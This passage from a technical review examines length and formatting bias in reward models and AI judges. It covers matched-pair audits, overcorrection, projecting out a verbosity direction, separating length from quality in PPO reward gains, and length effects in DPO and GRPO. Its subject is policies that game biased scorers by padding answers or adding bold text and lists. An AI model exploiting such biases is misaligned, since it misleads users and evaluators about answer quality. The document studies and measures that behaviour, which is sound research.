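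The design of the runs may also have contributed to the difference. Zhang and colleagues updated the reference model in each round of iterative DPO, so the KL penalty limited the distance from the previous round rather than from the original SFT model. They set the KL coefficient to 0.1 for DPO but started PPO at 0.01, and the looser penalty could account for some of PPO's extra formatting. The experiment supports the claim that online training exploits a biased reward model faster, but it does not measure how much of the difference comes from the fresh answers.

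### Why labellers choose longer answers

If labellers choose longer answers because they are more complete, a reward model that rewards length is partly right, and correcting for length could remove useful information. Labellers may also take length as a sign of effort, or lack the time to check whether the extra text is useful. This is more likely when they are told to give a single overall verdict, because length can influence the verdict without anyone deciding that it should.

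Many people do want more detail. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the PRISM data, in which 1,396 participants rated answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more points, the largest effect of the twelve features measured. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. The method for finding these requests missed most of them, so the true shares are probably higher. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, which suggests a stable preference. However, PRISM dates from late 2023 and its median answer had 57 words, so the preference for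 longer answers may not hold once answers reach 500 words.

The same data suggest that length affects how accurate an answer seems. Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names had almost no relation to this perception. Density is a crude measure of information, and a longer answer can contain more facts in total at the same density. A medical study provides stronger evidence against the explanation that people prefer longer answers because they are more complete. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria.

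An experiment can separate an AI labeller's preference for completeness from a preference for mere length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five AI judges a choice between an answer and a padded version of it, and between a complete answer and a truncated one. Three judges favoured the padded answer, though they chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time. A Claude model slightly disfavoured the padding and chose the complete answer 96% of the time. Length bias in AI labels therefore depends on the model that produced them, and GPT-4's biases in the older datasets may not carry over to its successors.

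The closest equivalent for human experts is a follow-up experiment by Yang and colleagues. Lawyers had already compared pairs of documents that a model wrote to three standards: excellent, good and intermediate. The researchers kept the excellent document in each pair but replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs again. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% when it was the longer one.

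Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length with a simple model, in which length helps the excellent document when it is longer and hurts it equally when it is shorter:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives 13.3 percentage points for length (L) and 7.0 for everything else (Q), so about two-thirds of the original advantage is associated with length. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 44% to 94%. Yang and colleagues warn that L does not measure bias alone, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

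Other details of the study suggest that the lawyers used length as a quick cue. They chose the better document, which was almost always the longer one, 64.0% of the time when the two differed by less than about 340 words and 65.7% when they differed by more than about 960. If they had been rewarding extra content, the larger gap should have raised that rate more. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, enough to read about 480 words at 250 words a minute, but in half of the pairs the documents differed in length by at least 595 words. Each lawyer saw the same three documents in different pairings, so they had already done some of the reading, but many probably skimmed.

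Voters on public sites have even less reason to read closely. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French site of that name, acknowledges that some users may rely on length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully, but it does not measure how many do. One way to measure this is to record how annotators move through the prompt and the two answers before they decide, as *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) does.

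The form of the question also changes the result. When Yang and colleagues had lawyers score documents against a detailed list of criteria instead of choosing between them, the better document scored higher only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% in direct comparisons. Since the better document was nearly always the longer one, the criteria may have reduced the lawyers' preference for length. The criteria may also have missed qualities that the lawyers noticed when they compared whole documents, and the study's results are consistent with either explanation. Scoring was also slower, taking a median of 4.73 minutes per document.

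Annotators can also rate length separately, so that an auditor can see when those ratings correlate with overall preference. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) define verbosity relative to the prompt. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, and an answer that restates the question and explains itself is verbose. However, repetition and rich detail both count as verbosity, so finding padding would require another label for whether the extra text is useful.

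## Testing reward models and AI judges

Auditing preference pairs shows which biases a scorer could have learned, but a developer has to test the scorer itself to find out whether it learned them. The simplest test is whether longer answers get higher scores, but this can happen even if the scorer has no length bias or is biased towards shorter answers.

### Why a correlation with length is not enough

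*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models: the older DeBERTa model, three newer ones from Skywork, and AllenAI-Llama-8B from the Allen Institute for AI. On RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, all five tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. In the study's maths test, DeBERTa picked correct solutions more often when they were verbose, but the four newer models picked them less often.

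One reason for the mismatch is that longer answers are sometimes better, and even a reward model that scores only for accuracy will then rate them higher.

Another problem is that these correlations often pool answers to different prompts, when only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter. A reward model could score every answer to a coding question 3 points higher than every reply to a greeting without affecting those differences. Since coding answers are also longer, reward would then correlate with length across the pool even if length never affected which answer to a prompt scored higher. *One Bias After Another* measured both kinds of correlation on 64 sampled answers to each of 512 chat prompts. The mean absolute correlation across the five reward models was 0.32 for pooled answers but only 0.10 for answers to the same prompt.

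An auditor who controls for the wrong variable can miss a judge's length bias. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), an AI judge scored maths problems that the researchers treated as equally good, so its scores should not have depended on length. The scores still correlated with the problem's length, its difficulty and the length of the judge's written rationale. When the researchers held rationale length fixed, the correlations with problem length and difficulty were no longer significant. The judge may still have a length bias, because longer problems may have led to longer rationales, which then changed the scores. Controlling for rationale length would hide that effect.

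### Changing one thing at a time

A matched pair avoids most of these problems. The auditor takes an answer, changes only its length or format, and gives both versions to the scorer. One version might be "Rinse the rice, then simmer it for twelve minutes" and the other the same instructions as two bullet points. The prompt and the facts are the same, so any difference in score comes from the layout. The auditor repeats this for a few hundred answers and calculates how often the altered version wins, counting a tie as half a win. A win rate of 50% means the scorer has no overall preference. With 200 pairs, anything from 43% to 57% is compatible with no preference.

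AI judges need an extra precaution because they see both answers at once and may prefer whichever comes first. If an auditor always put the longer answer first, this preference would look like length bias. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked judges to compare two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8% of the time. Zheng and colleagues suggest running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only when the same answer wins twice. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also uses both orders in its length test, which compares 200 answers with versions padded by hand with filler sentences.

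The win rate measures how consistent a preference is but not how strong. A reward model that adds 0.01 to every list would score the list higher in all 200 pairs, although a bonus that small would rarely decide between answers that differ in quality. The average difference in score is therefore also worth recording and comparing with the usual spread of scores among answers to the same prompt.

### Removing formats from finished answers

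Zhang and colleagues made 200 matched pairs for each of six formats by removing the format from answers. The answers came from seven open chat models, and the prompts from a public chat arena. The table shows how often six scorers preferred the version with the format. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic are AI judges, and the other four are preference or reward models.

| Scorer | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative openings |
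|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% | 47.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |

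All six scorers strongly favoured bold text, but their results for the other formats differed. FsfairX chose the version with emoji 15% of the time, while Skywork-Critic chose it 97% of the time. Each format needs a separate result because opposite biases can cancel out in an average. ArmoRM almost always chose bold text and usually rejected links, yet its six win rates average 49%. Zhang and colleagues say that ArmoRM's design, which scores several aspects of quality separately, reduces format bias. Its results for lists and emoji fit that explanation, but its 27% win rate for links shows a bias against them.

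The 75.75% figure for GPT-4 Turbo on lists does not match the paper's own breakdown of 44.5% wins, 53% ties and 2.5% losses, which gives 71% if a tie counts as half a win. By that breakdown, GPT-4 Turbo chose the list about 95% of the time when it did not call a tie. Zhang and colleagues also tested Zephyr-Beta, a chat model trained with DPO, by calculating its implicit reward. It chose the bold version only 37.5% of the time. Its preference for lists is unclear, because the paper gives 50% in one table and 82% in another.

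OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several biases. The retraining reduced the preference for bold text from 95.5% to 77.5% but raised the preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%, an increase too large to be chance with 200 pairs. Zhang and colleagues point out that the retraining did not address format bias, which explains why the bias survived but not why the preference for lists grew. A developer who retrains a reward model to remove biases should therefore repeat every format test, including those for biases that the retraining did not target.

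These tests compare an answer only with a copy of itself, so they do not show whether formatting can outweigh a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which it did. In one, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 first preferred answer B, which set out the trigonometry more formally, but switched to answer A after the researchers added bold text to it. Both answers gave the correct length, about 148.5 metres. Two examples cannot show how often this happens, but an auditor could estimate the rate by repeating the comparison of A, B and bolded A on a few hundred prompts.

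### When a correction for length goes too far

To test whether length can outweigh correctness, *One Bias After Another* used sets of three solutions to the same grade-school maths problem: a concise correct one, a verbose correct one and an incorrect one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, generated 100 solutions to each problem, from which the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect. These were similar in length, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer, adding explanation and context but keeping the same answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words.

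The first two columns of numbers show how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last two show the same measure after the researchers removed a verbosity signal from the reward model.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
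| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the usual length bias, since it did well only when the correct solution was much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct solution was long, so it scored a wrong solution above a long correct one in almost half of cases.

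*One Bias After Another* attributes this reversal to overcorrection, in which a fix for length bias makes the scorer penalise long answers even when they are better. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for verbosity. The paper also cites Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and make the resulting models perform worse.

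The evidence that curation caused the penalty is indirect, because the study does not compare the same reward model trained with and without curation. The three Skywork models share a training method but start from different language models, and they lost between 7.5 and 13.9 points on verbose solutions, so the starting model may affect the size of the penalty.

Errors in the verbose solutions could also explain part of the drop. The researchers describe checking the sampled solutions for correctness, but not the rewrites. The model that wrote the rewrites is fairly small and could have introduced mistakes, which a good reward model should penalise. If the reward model chose an incorrect rewrite over the other incorrect solution half the time, about 80% of the rewrites would have to be wrong to explain AllenAI-Llama-8B's full 25-point drop. That is implausible, because the model was rewriting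 correct solutions. For Skywork-Llama-8B's 7.5-point drop, about 30% would be enough, which is harder to rule out. A team repeating the test could discard rewrites whose final number had changed, though this would still miss errors in the steps.

The penalty may also matter less for answers of ordinary length. The researchers sampled 64 solutions to each maths problem from a smaller Llama model and measured the correlation between reward and length within each problem. The correlation was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the four newer reward models. These solutions may not have been long enough to trigger the penalty. But a policy that adds long explanations might trigger it, and would then learn to cut them even where they help.

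### Removing the verbosity direction

The correction in the last two columns of the table works on the reward model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. In the final layer, the activation at the last token of an answer is a list of numbers, **h**, that the model converts into a reward. The researchers average **h** over verbose correct solutions and again over concise correct ones, then subtract the second average from the first. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction, **p**, along which the activation tends to move as a solution becomes more verbose. The correction removes the part of each activation that lies along this direction:

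$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The term $\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ measures how far the activation extends along **p**, and α sets the fraction of that component to remove. For length, the researchers use α = 1, which removes all of it.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first of which tracks verbosity. A verbose solution has the activation (3, 4) and a concise one (1, 4). If the reward is 0.5 times the first number plus 0.2 times the second, the verbose solution gets 2.3 and the concise one 1.3. Setting the first number to 0 changes both activations to (0, 4), so both solutions get 0.8. If the weight on the first number is −0.5, as in an overcorrected model, the verbose solution gets −0.7 and the concise one 0.3 before this change, and both get 0.8 after it. The same step can therefore correct a bias for or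 against verbosity without retraining the reward model.

In the maths test, the correction restored much of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models. AllenAI-Llama-8B rose from 56.2% to 75.5% on verbose solutions, close to its 81.9% on concise ones. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. After the correction, DeBERTa scored slightly below chance on both kinds of solution, which suggests that its high score on verbose solutions had come from their length.

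These results do not show whether the rewrites contained errors. The researchers built **p** by comparing verbose rewrites with concise originals, so **p** may capture any difference between them, including mistakes or an unnatural style.

A model may also represent verbosity along more than one direction in its activations. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell verbose solutions from concise ones, then removed the direction it had used and tried again. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier's score fell from 0.996 to 0.509 for AllenAI-Llama-8B but only from 1.000 to 0.770 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Projecting out one direction would therefore leave some information about verbosity in the smaller model.

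Outside the maths test, the correction had mixed effects. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count this as no meaningful loss because they allowed for a drop of 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. An auditor who looked only at correlations would conclude that the correction made AllenAI-Llama-8B more biased, even though the correction reduced that model's penalty on long correct solutions.

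The researchers also used the corrected reward models to choose the best of 64 maths solutions. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the improvement came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by no more than 0.2 points. For open-ended chat prompts, they built new directions from the longest and shortest sampled answers. They compared the corrected models' choices with the original models' choices using a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result as if both answers had the same length. Four corrected models won slightly more than half the comparisons, but AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had the largest penalty in the maths test, won only 46.2%.

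### Testing AI judges

A developer who uses a commercial model as a judge usually cannot change its activations, but can still test it with matched pairs, which require only its verdicts. Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the new list above the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that covered everything twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer answer.

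Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers, and GPT-4 on 8.7%. The same judges always called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the failures came from the repeated list. With only 23 answers, GPT-4's two failures are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 28%. Repeating a whole list is an obvious fault, so a judge that detects it may still reward subtler padding. *Judging the Judges* found that newer judges still differ on its padding test.

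Some benchmarks test whether an attractive feature can make a wrong answer win by giving that feature only to the wrong answer. Comparing an answer with a padded copy of itself cannot show this. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs wrong answers that have equations, step headings and labels with correct answers in plain text. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI judges rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

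A judge may also choose a wrong answer because it does not know the right one. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, call this a judgment error rather than a bias. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made a judgment error, but one that accepts it only when it appears under a bold heading has a bias. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases, including length and attractive formatting, with 500 examples of each drawn from human preference data. It measures bias only on comparisons that the judge got right before the researchers added the biasing feature. If a judge got 80 of 100 original comparisons right and then got 20 of those 80 wrong, the feature changed a quarter of its correct verdicts.

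An earlier benchmark in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. Zhou and colleagues point out that a judge can score well on this measure by being wrong both times. They tested 11 judges that write out a verdict and 7 that output only a score, as reward models do. Both groups had clear biases, but individual judges varied widely in susceptibility. A developer therefore cannot infer a judge's length bias from its type and needs to test the particular model.

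JudgeBiasBench also uses a strong language model to discard examples in which the added feature seems to have changed which answer is better. This helps remove faulty examples, but the checking model may have the same biases as the judges being tested. If bold text makes it rate the wrong answer higher, it will discard examples that would have revealed this bias in other judges.

Tests that attach the feature only to wrong answers also cannot detect overcorrection, because a judge that always chose the shorter, plainer answer would get a perfect score. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), which tests judges that can handle images, avoids this by including some pairs with a long correct solution and a short wrong one, and others with the reverse. If a judge is much more accurate on one kind of pair, the difference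 shows whether it favors long or short answers. In the benchmark's hardest cases, the correct response is a bare final answer and the wrong one is a long chain of reasoning from a strong model.

Benchmarks can also prevent length from helping a judge. *JudgeBench* (2024) takes both answers in each of its 350 pairs from the same model. Correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561, so preferring longer answers gives a judge little or no advantage overall. This makes JudgeBench a good test of whether a judge can recognise correct answers, but it does not measure how the judge reacts to length. All of these tests depend on researchers knowing which biases to look for. *BiasScope* (2026) uses a language model to search for biases that are not on a predefined list.

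### When the pairs do not match

Matched pairs can mislead if the editing also changes the quality of the writing. Deleting the asterisks around a bold phrase changes only the formatting, but removing the numbers and line breaks from a list can leave fragments that are harder to read than ordinary prose. If the original list then scores higher, the cause may be the poor writing in the edited version. An auditor can check for this by also turning well-written paragraphs into lists. If lists score higher in both sets of pairs, clumsy editing is unlikely to be the cause.

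Lengthening an answer without changing anything else is harder. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that rewriting can change an answer's fluency or style even when it adds no information. It also notes that comparing sampled answers of different lengths instead does not keep their quality equal. A change of style can alter the score by itself. *One Bias After Another* found that rewards correlate weakly with how typical a text is of a particular language model (up to 0.37, for one combination of reward model and language model). If a different model lengthens the answers, the auditor may be measuring a preference for that model's style. One remedy is to have the same model write two new versions, one at the original length and one longer, and compare those.

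Rewriting can also add useful content. *One Bias After Another* cites a proposal by Hu and colleagues (2025) to explain length bias by separating how desirable a response is from how densely it conveys information. This distinction helps show what different tests measure. The repeated list adds words without information, so a judge has no good reason to prefer it. The instructions for the verbose maths solutions asked for more explanation and context, which a struggling pupil might want more than an expert would. A preference for those solutions is therefore weaker evidence of bias than a preference for the repeated list.

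For the same reason, a 50% win rate is not always the right target. The shorter version should win well over half the time if the longer one only repeats itself, but the longer one should usually win if the user asked for a detailed explanation. *One Bias After Another* sets the narrower target that verbosity alone should never make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer. By that standard, a reward model may score a concise correct solution above a verbose correct one, as long as it scores both above the incorrect one.

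A developer can apply this idea to open-ended questions by grouping test pairs by which version should win. For example, one group might contain padded answers, another answers with a necessary step removed, and a third answers in which the extra detail is optional. A scorer with a length bias will do badly on the first group, and an overcorrected scorer will do badly on the second. But a single win rate across all three groups could be close to 50% for both scorers.

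## Measuring how much of a training gain is length

A biased reward model does harm only when the policy exploits the bias. Developers can't tell from a rising average reward whether this has happened, because the reward rises whether answers get better or just longer. If they keep outputs from before and after training, they can estimate how much of the rise would have remained with answer lengths unchanged.

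### How a mild bias becomes a large change

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small open model, Pythia 2.8B, with DPO on two sets of human preferences. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 in Reddit summaries. But the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β, which let the policy move further from the SFT model, produced longer answers.

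This amplification happens partly because, as Wang and colleagues argue, optimisation favours features that are easy to produce. A model that sometimes writes a third paragraph only has to do so more often, but it may lack the knowledge to diagnose a broken boiler correctly. The training curves from Park and colleagues fit this account. In dialogue, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass over the data. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. GPT-4's length bias may have contributed to the early peak.

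The other reason is that the policy's answers move beyond the lengths in the preference data, where the reward model can only extrapolate. Accuracy on held-out pairs does not expose this weakness. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Loose lips sink ships* that the shortcut can work just as well on test pairs that resemble the training pairs, then fail when PPO changes the kind of answers the reward model has to score.

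Length can then grow until something else stops it. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers under PPO approached the model's maximum generation length. If a policy's average length levels off near such a limit, the limit may be the cause. Raising it would show whether the reward still favours longer answers.

### The reward gain at equal length

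Singhal and colleagues devised a way to separate the part of a reward gain that comes from longer answers. They sampled answers from the SFT model and the trained policy, scored them all with the reward model, and sorted them into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the policy's. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers it held from both models combined:

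$$\text{gain at equal length} = \sum_b w_b\,(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}})$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of all answers that fall in bucket b. Dividing the result by the total reward gain gives the fraction of the gain that does not come from a shift towards longer answers.

A toy case with two buckets and 100 answers from each model shows the calculation.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward |
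|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80, each scoring 0 | 20, each scoring 1 | 0.2 |
| After training | 20, each scoring 0.1 | 80, each scoring 1.1 | 0.9 |

The total gain is 0.7. Within each length bucket, the reward rose by only 0.1, so the gain at equal length is 14% of the total. The other 86% comes from writing long answers more often.

The next table shows the results for the three Llama-7B policies. The last column gives the same calculation for the runs with a tripled KL penalty. Each dataset has its own reward model, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared between rows.

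| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length | Share with stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (web questions) | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |

On web questions, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. The estimate that only 2% came from anything else is fragile, because the average answer more than doubled in length and few length buckets contained answers from both models. The comparison therefore relied on unusually long SFT answers and unusually short PPO ones. With the stronger penalty, the PPO answers were much closer in length to the SFT answers, so the 15% estimate is better supported, although it describes a different policy. The paper's average rewards also imply somewhat different total gains (0.70,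 1.10 and 0.69 for the three rows), so none of the percentages is precise.

The share on technical questions is high partly because the policy had little room to gain reward from length. The SFT model's answers already averaged 203 tokens, and Singhal and colleagues stopped generation at 256. With a higher limit, length might have accounted for more of the gain.

On web questions, Singhal and colleagues set a maximum of 156 tokens during PPO training but 256 when they sampled answers for evaluation. If both limits count only the answer, the average answer after standard PPO, at 230 tokens, is longer than any the reward model scored during training. Cutting answers off at 156 tokens may have taught the policy to keep writing without teaching it where to stop. A developer can test for this by using the same limit in training and evaluation and counting how many answers reach it.

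### Running the decomposition on another model

The method pools answers to different prompts, so it has the same weakness as a pooled correlation between reward and length. A 200-token answer from the SFT model may respond to a complicated question, while a 200-token answer from the policy responds to a simple one. One remedy is to sample several SFT answers to each prompt and subtract their average reward from every score for that prompt before sorting the answers into buckets.

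The choice of weights matters when the gain differs between buckets. Suppose that in the toy case short answers had not improved and long ones had improved by 0.2, for a total gain of 0.76. The share of that gain that comes from improvement at equal length would be 13% when weighted by both models' answers, 5% when weighted by the SFT model's answers, and 21% when weighted by the policy's. A developer should report the gain in each bucket and the number of answers from each model, because a single percentage doesn't show these differences.

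Buckets of 20 tokens also suit short answers better than long ones. If the lengths of 500 answers span a thousand tokens or more, most buckets would hold only a few answers. Making bucket widths proportional to length, such as 10% of the answer length, would avoid this, but length would vary more within the longest buckets.

Even a careful decomposition of the reward into a part that depends on length and a part that does not cannot separate padding from quality, because longer answers may contain useful facts and a gain at equal length may come from bold text. If the policy has also started to use more lists, grouping answers by both length and whether they contain a list will show whether lists account for some of the remaining gain. Repeating the calculation with ratings from an independent judge would show whether the changes that raise the reward also raise the judge's ratings.

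### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with a reward that ignored content. It depended only on how close an answer came to a target length L:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length was 156 tokens for web questions, 120 for dialogue and 250 for technical questions. On web questions, an answer of 156 tokens scored 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens scored 0.5. Twelve simulated annotators, built on three OpenAI models including GPT-4, compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the win rate against the SFT model.

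| Method | Web questions | Dialogue | Technical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% | 257 tokens, 58% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 98 tokens, 64% | 252 tokens, 59% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 163 tokens, 51% | 248 tokens, 58% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 117 tokens, 52% | 249 tokens, 57% |

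The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. With 500 prompts per comparison, the standard error is about 2 points, so the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

The simulated annotators may themselves prefer longer answers, and the last row is a check for this. On web questions, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-only policy, yet won only 48% of comparisons. The result in dialogue was similar. A judge that looked only at length would have preferred the longest answers, so the length-only policy must have changed something besides length. On technical questions this control is uninformative, because every method produced similar lengths and win rates.

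The control does not fully rule out length bias. Picking the longest of eight samples may select answers that ramble or repeat themselves, and these faults could cancel the advantage of length. A judge might still favour longer answers when they are otherwise sound.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the improvement. Since the penalty discourages repetition and nonsense, the easiest way to write more may be to add description that is already likely under the SFT model. Without the penalty, answers to web questions and dialogue responses became even longer but won less often, which supports this explanation. The experiment did not measure whether the extra description was accurate or useful.

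On web questions, the length-only policy won almost as often as standard PPO while using about half as many tokens. Much of standard PPO's extra length therefore added little to its win rate, even with judges suspected of favoring longer answers. The comparison somewhat favors the length-only reward, because the researchers chose each target length after finding that it made answers longer but not too long.

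This experiment shows that, for three Llama-7B policies and one set of AI judges, a win over the SFT model was not evidence that the reward model had taught anything beyond length. But two policies can beat the same opponent equally often with quite different answers, and the paper does not report a direct comparison between the length-only policy and the normal one. A team can make that comparison on its own model by training a length-only policy as a baseline and judging it directly against the normal one. Later papers sometimes draw a broader conclusion than the experiment supports. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study of models that process images, cites it under a heading which states that length explains most of the apparent gain in chat RLHF.

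### Length in the DPO objective

The reward model was the main cause of longer answers in these PPO runs, but a training algorithm can add a length effect of its own. In DPO, the implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

DPO's implicit reward for an answer is a sum with one term per token, each comparing the token's probability under the policy with its probability under the SFT model. Longer answers have more terms, so the margin, which is the difference in implicit reward between two answers, depends on their lengths as well as on how much each token's probability changed. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of a preferred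 answer when it is longer than the rejected answer and underestimates it when it is shorter.

The effect depends on whether the log ratios are positive or negative. In the table, β is 0.1. In the first column of margins, the assumed average log ratio per token is 0.05 for the preferred answer and 0.03 for the rejected one. In the second, the averages are −0.03 and −0.05. The preferred answer's average is 0.02 higher in every case.

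| Preferred / rejected length | Margin, positive log ratios | Margin, negative log ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 tokens | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 200 / 100 tokens | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 50 / 100 tokens | −0.05 | 0.35 |

Lu and colleagues describe the first pattern. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. In the table, raising the margin from 0.20 to 0.70 cuts the weight by about a quarter. But the preferred answer is now twice as long, so the update raises the probability of twice as many tokens, and the pair can still have a stronger effect overall.

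*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found the second pattern. In 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, DPO's loss was large when the preferred answer was longer and small when it was shorter. A large loss means a small or negative margin, the opposite of an overestimated reward. Negative log ratios would explain this. They would also strengthen the length effect, because pairs with longer preferred answers would have more tokens and more weight. The two papers report different patterns in the margin, but both conclude that the sum pushes the policy towards longer answers.

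To separate this effect from that of the labels, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one where the preferred answer was always longer and one where it was always shorter. Length predicts the label perfectly in both, so if the labels were the only cause, the implicit reward should behave similarly on both. They report that it was too high on the first subset and too low on the second. However, the subsets may also differ in content, since a short answer that beats a long one is probably better in some other respect.

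Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but that length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the policy's own answers. They interpret this as a failure outside the training data, like that of a separate reward model. But part of the correlation follows from how the reward is calculated. When a policy generates the text, the expected log ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if the policy has learned nothing about length. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens before measuring the correlation would remove much of this effect.

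Developers still adjust DPO for this reason. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a one-billion-parameter model, replaces the sum with the mean per token. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) claims to prove that DPO is sensitive to length and reports that a modified objective shortens outputs by 10% to 40%. This reduction does not show that the original objective made the outputs long, because a length penalty can shorten answers whatever the cause of their length.

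### Length in GRPO and PPO

GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which is positive if the answer's reward is above the average of the group sampled for the same prompt and negative if it is below. The original GRPO loss divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. An advantage of −1 therefore pushes down each token by 0.01 in a 100-token answer, but by only 0.0025 in a 400-token one. The same division pushes up the tokens of a good short answer more than those of a good long one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, conclude that GRPO favours short answers among the good ones and long answers among the bad ones.

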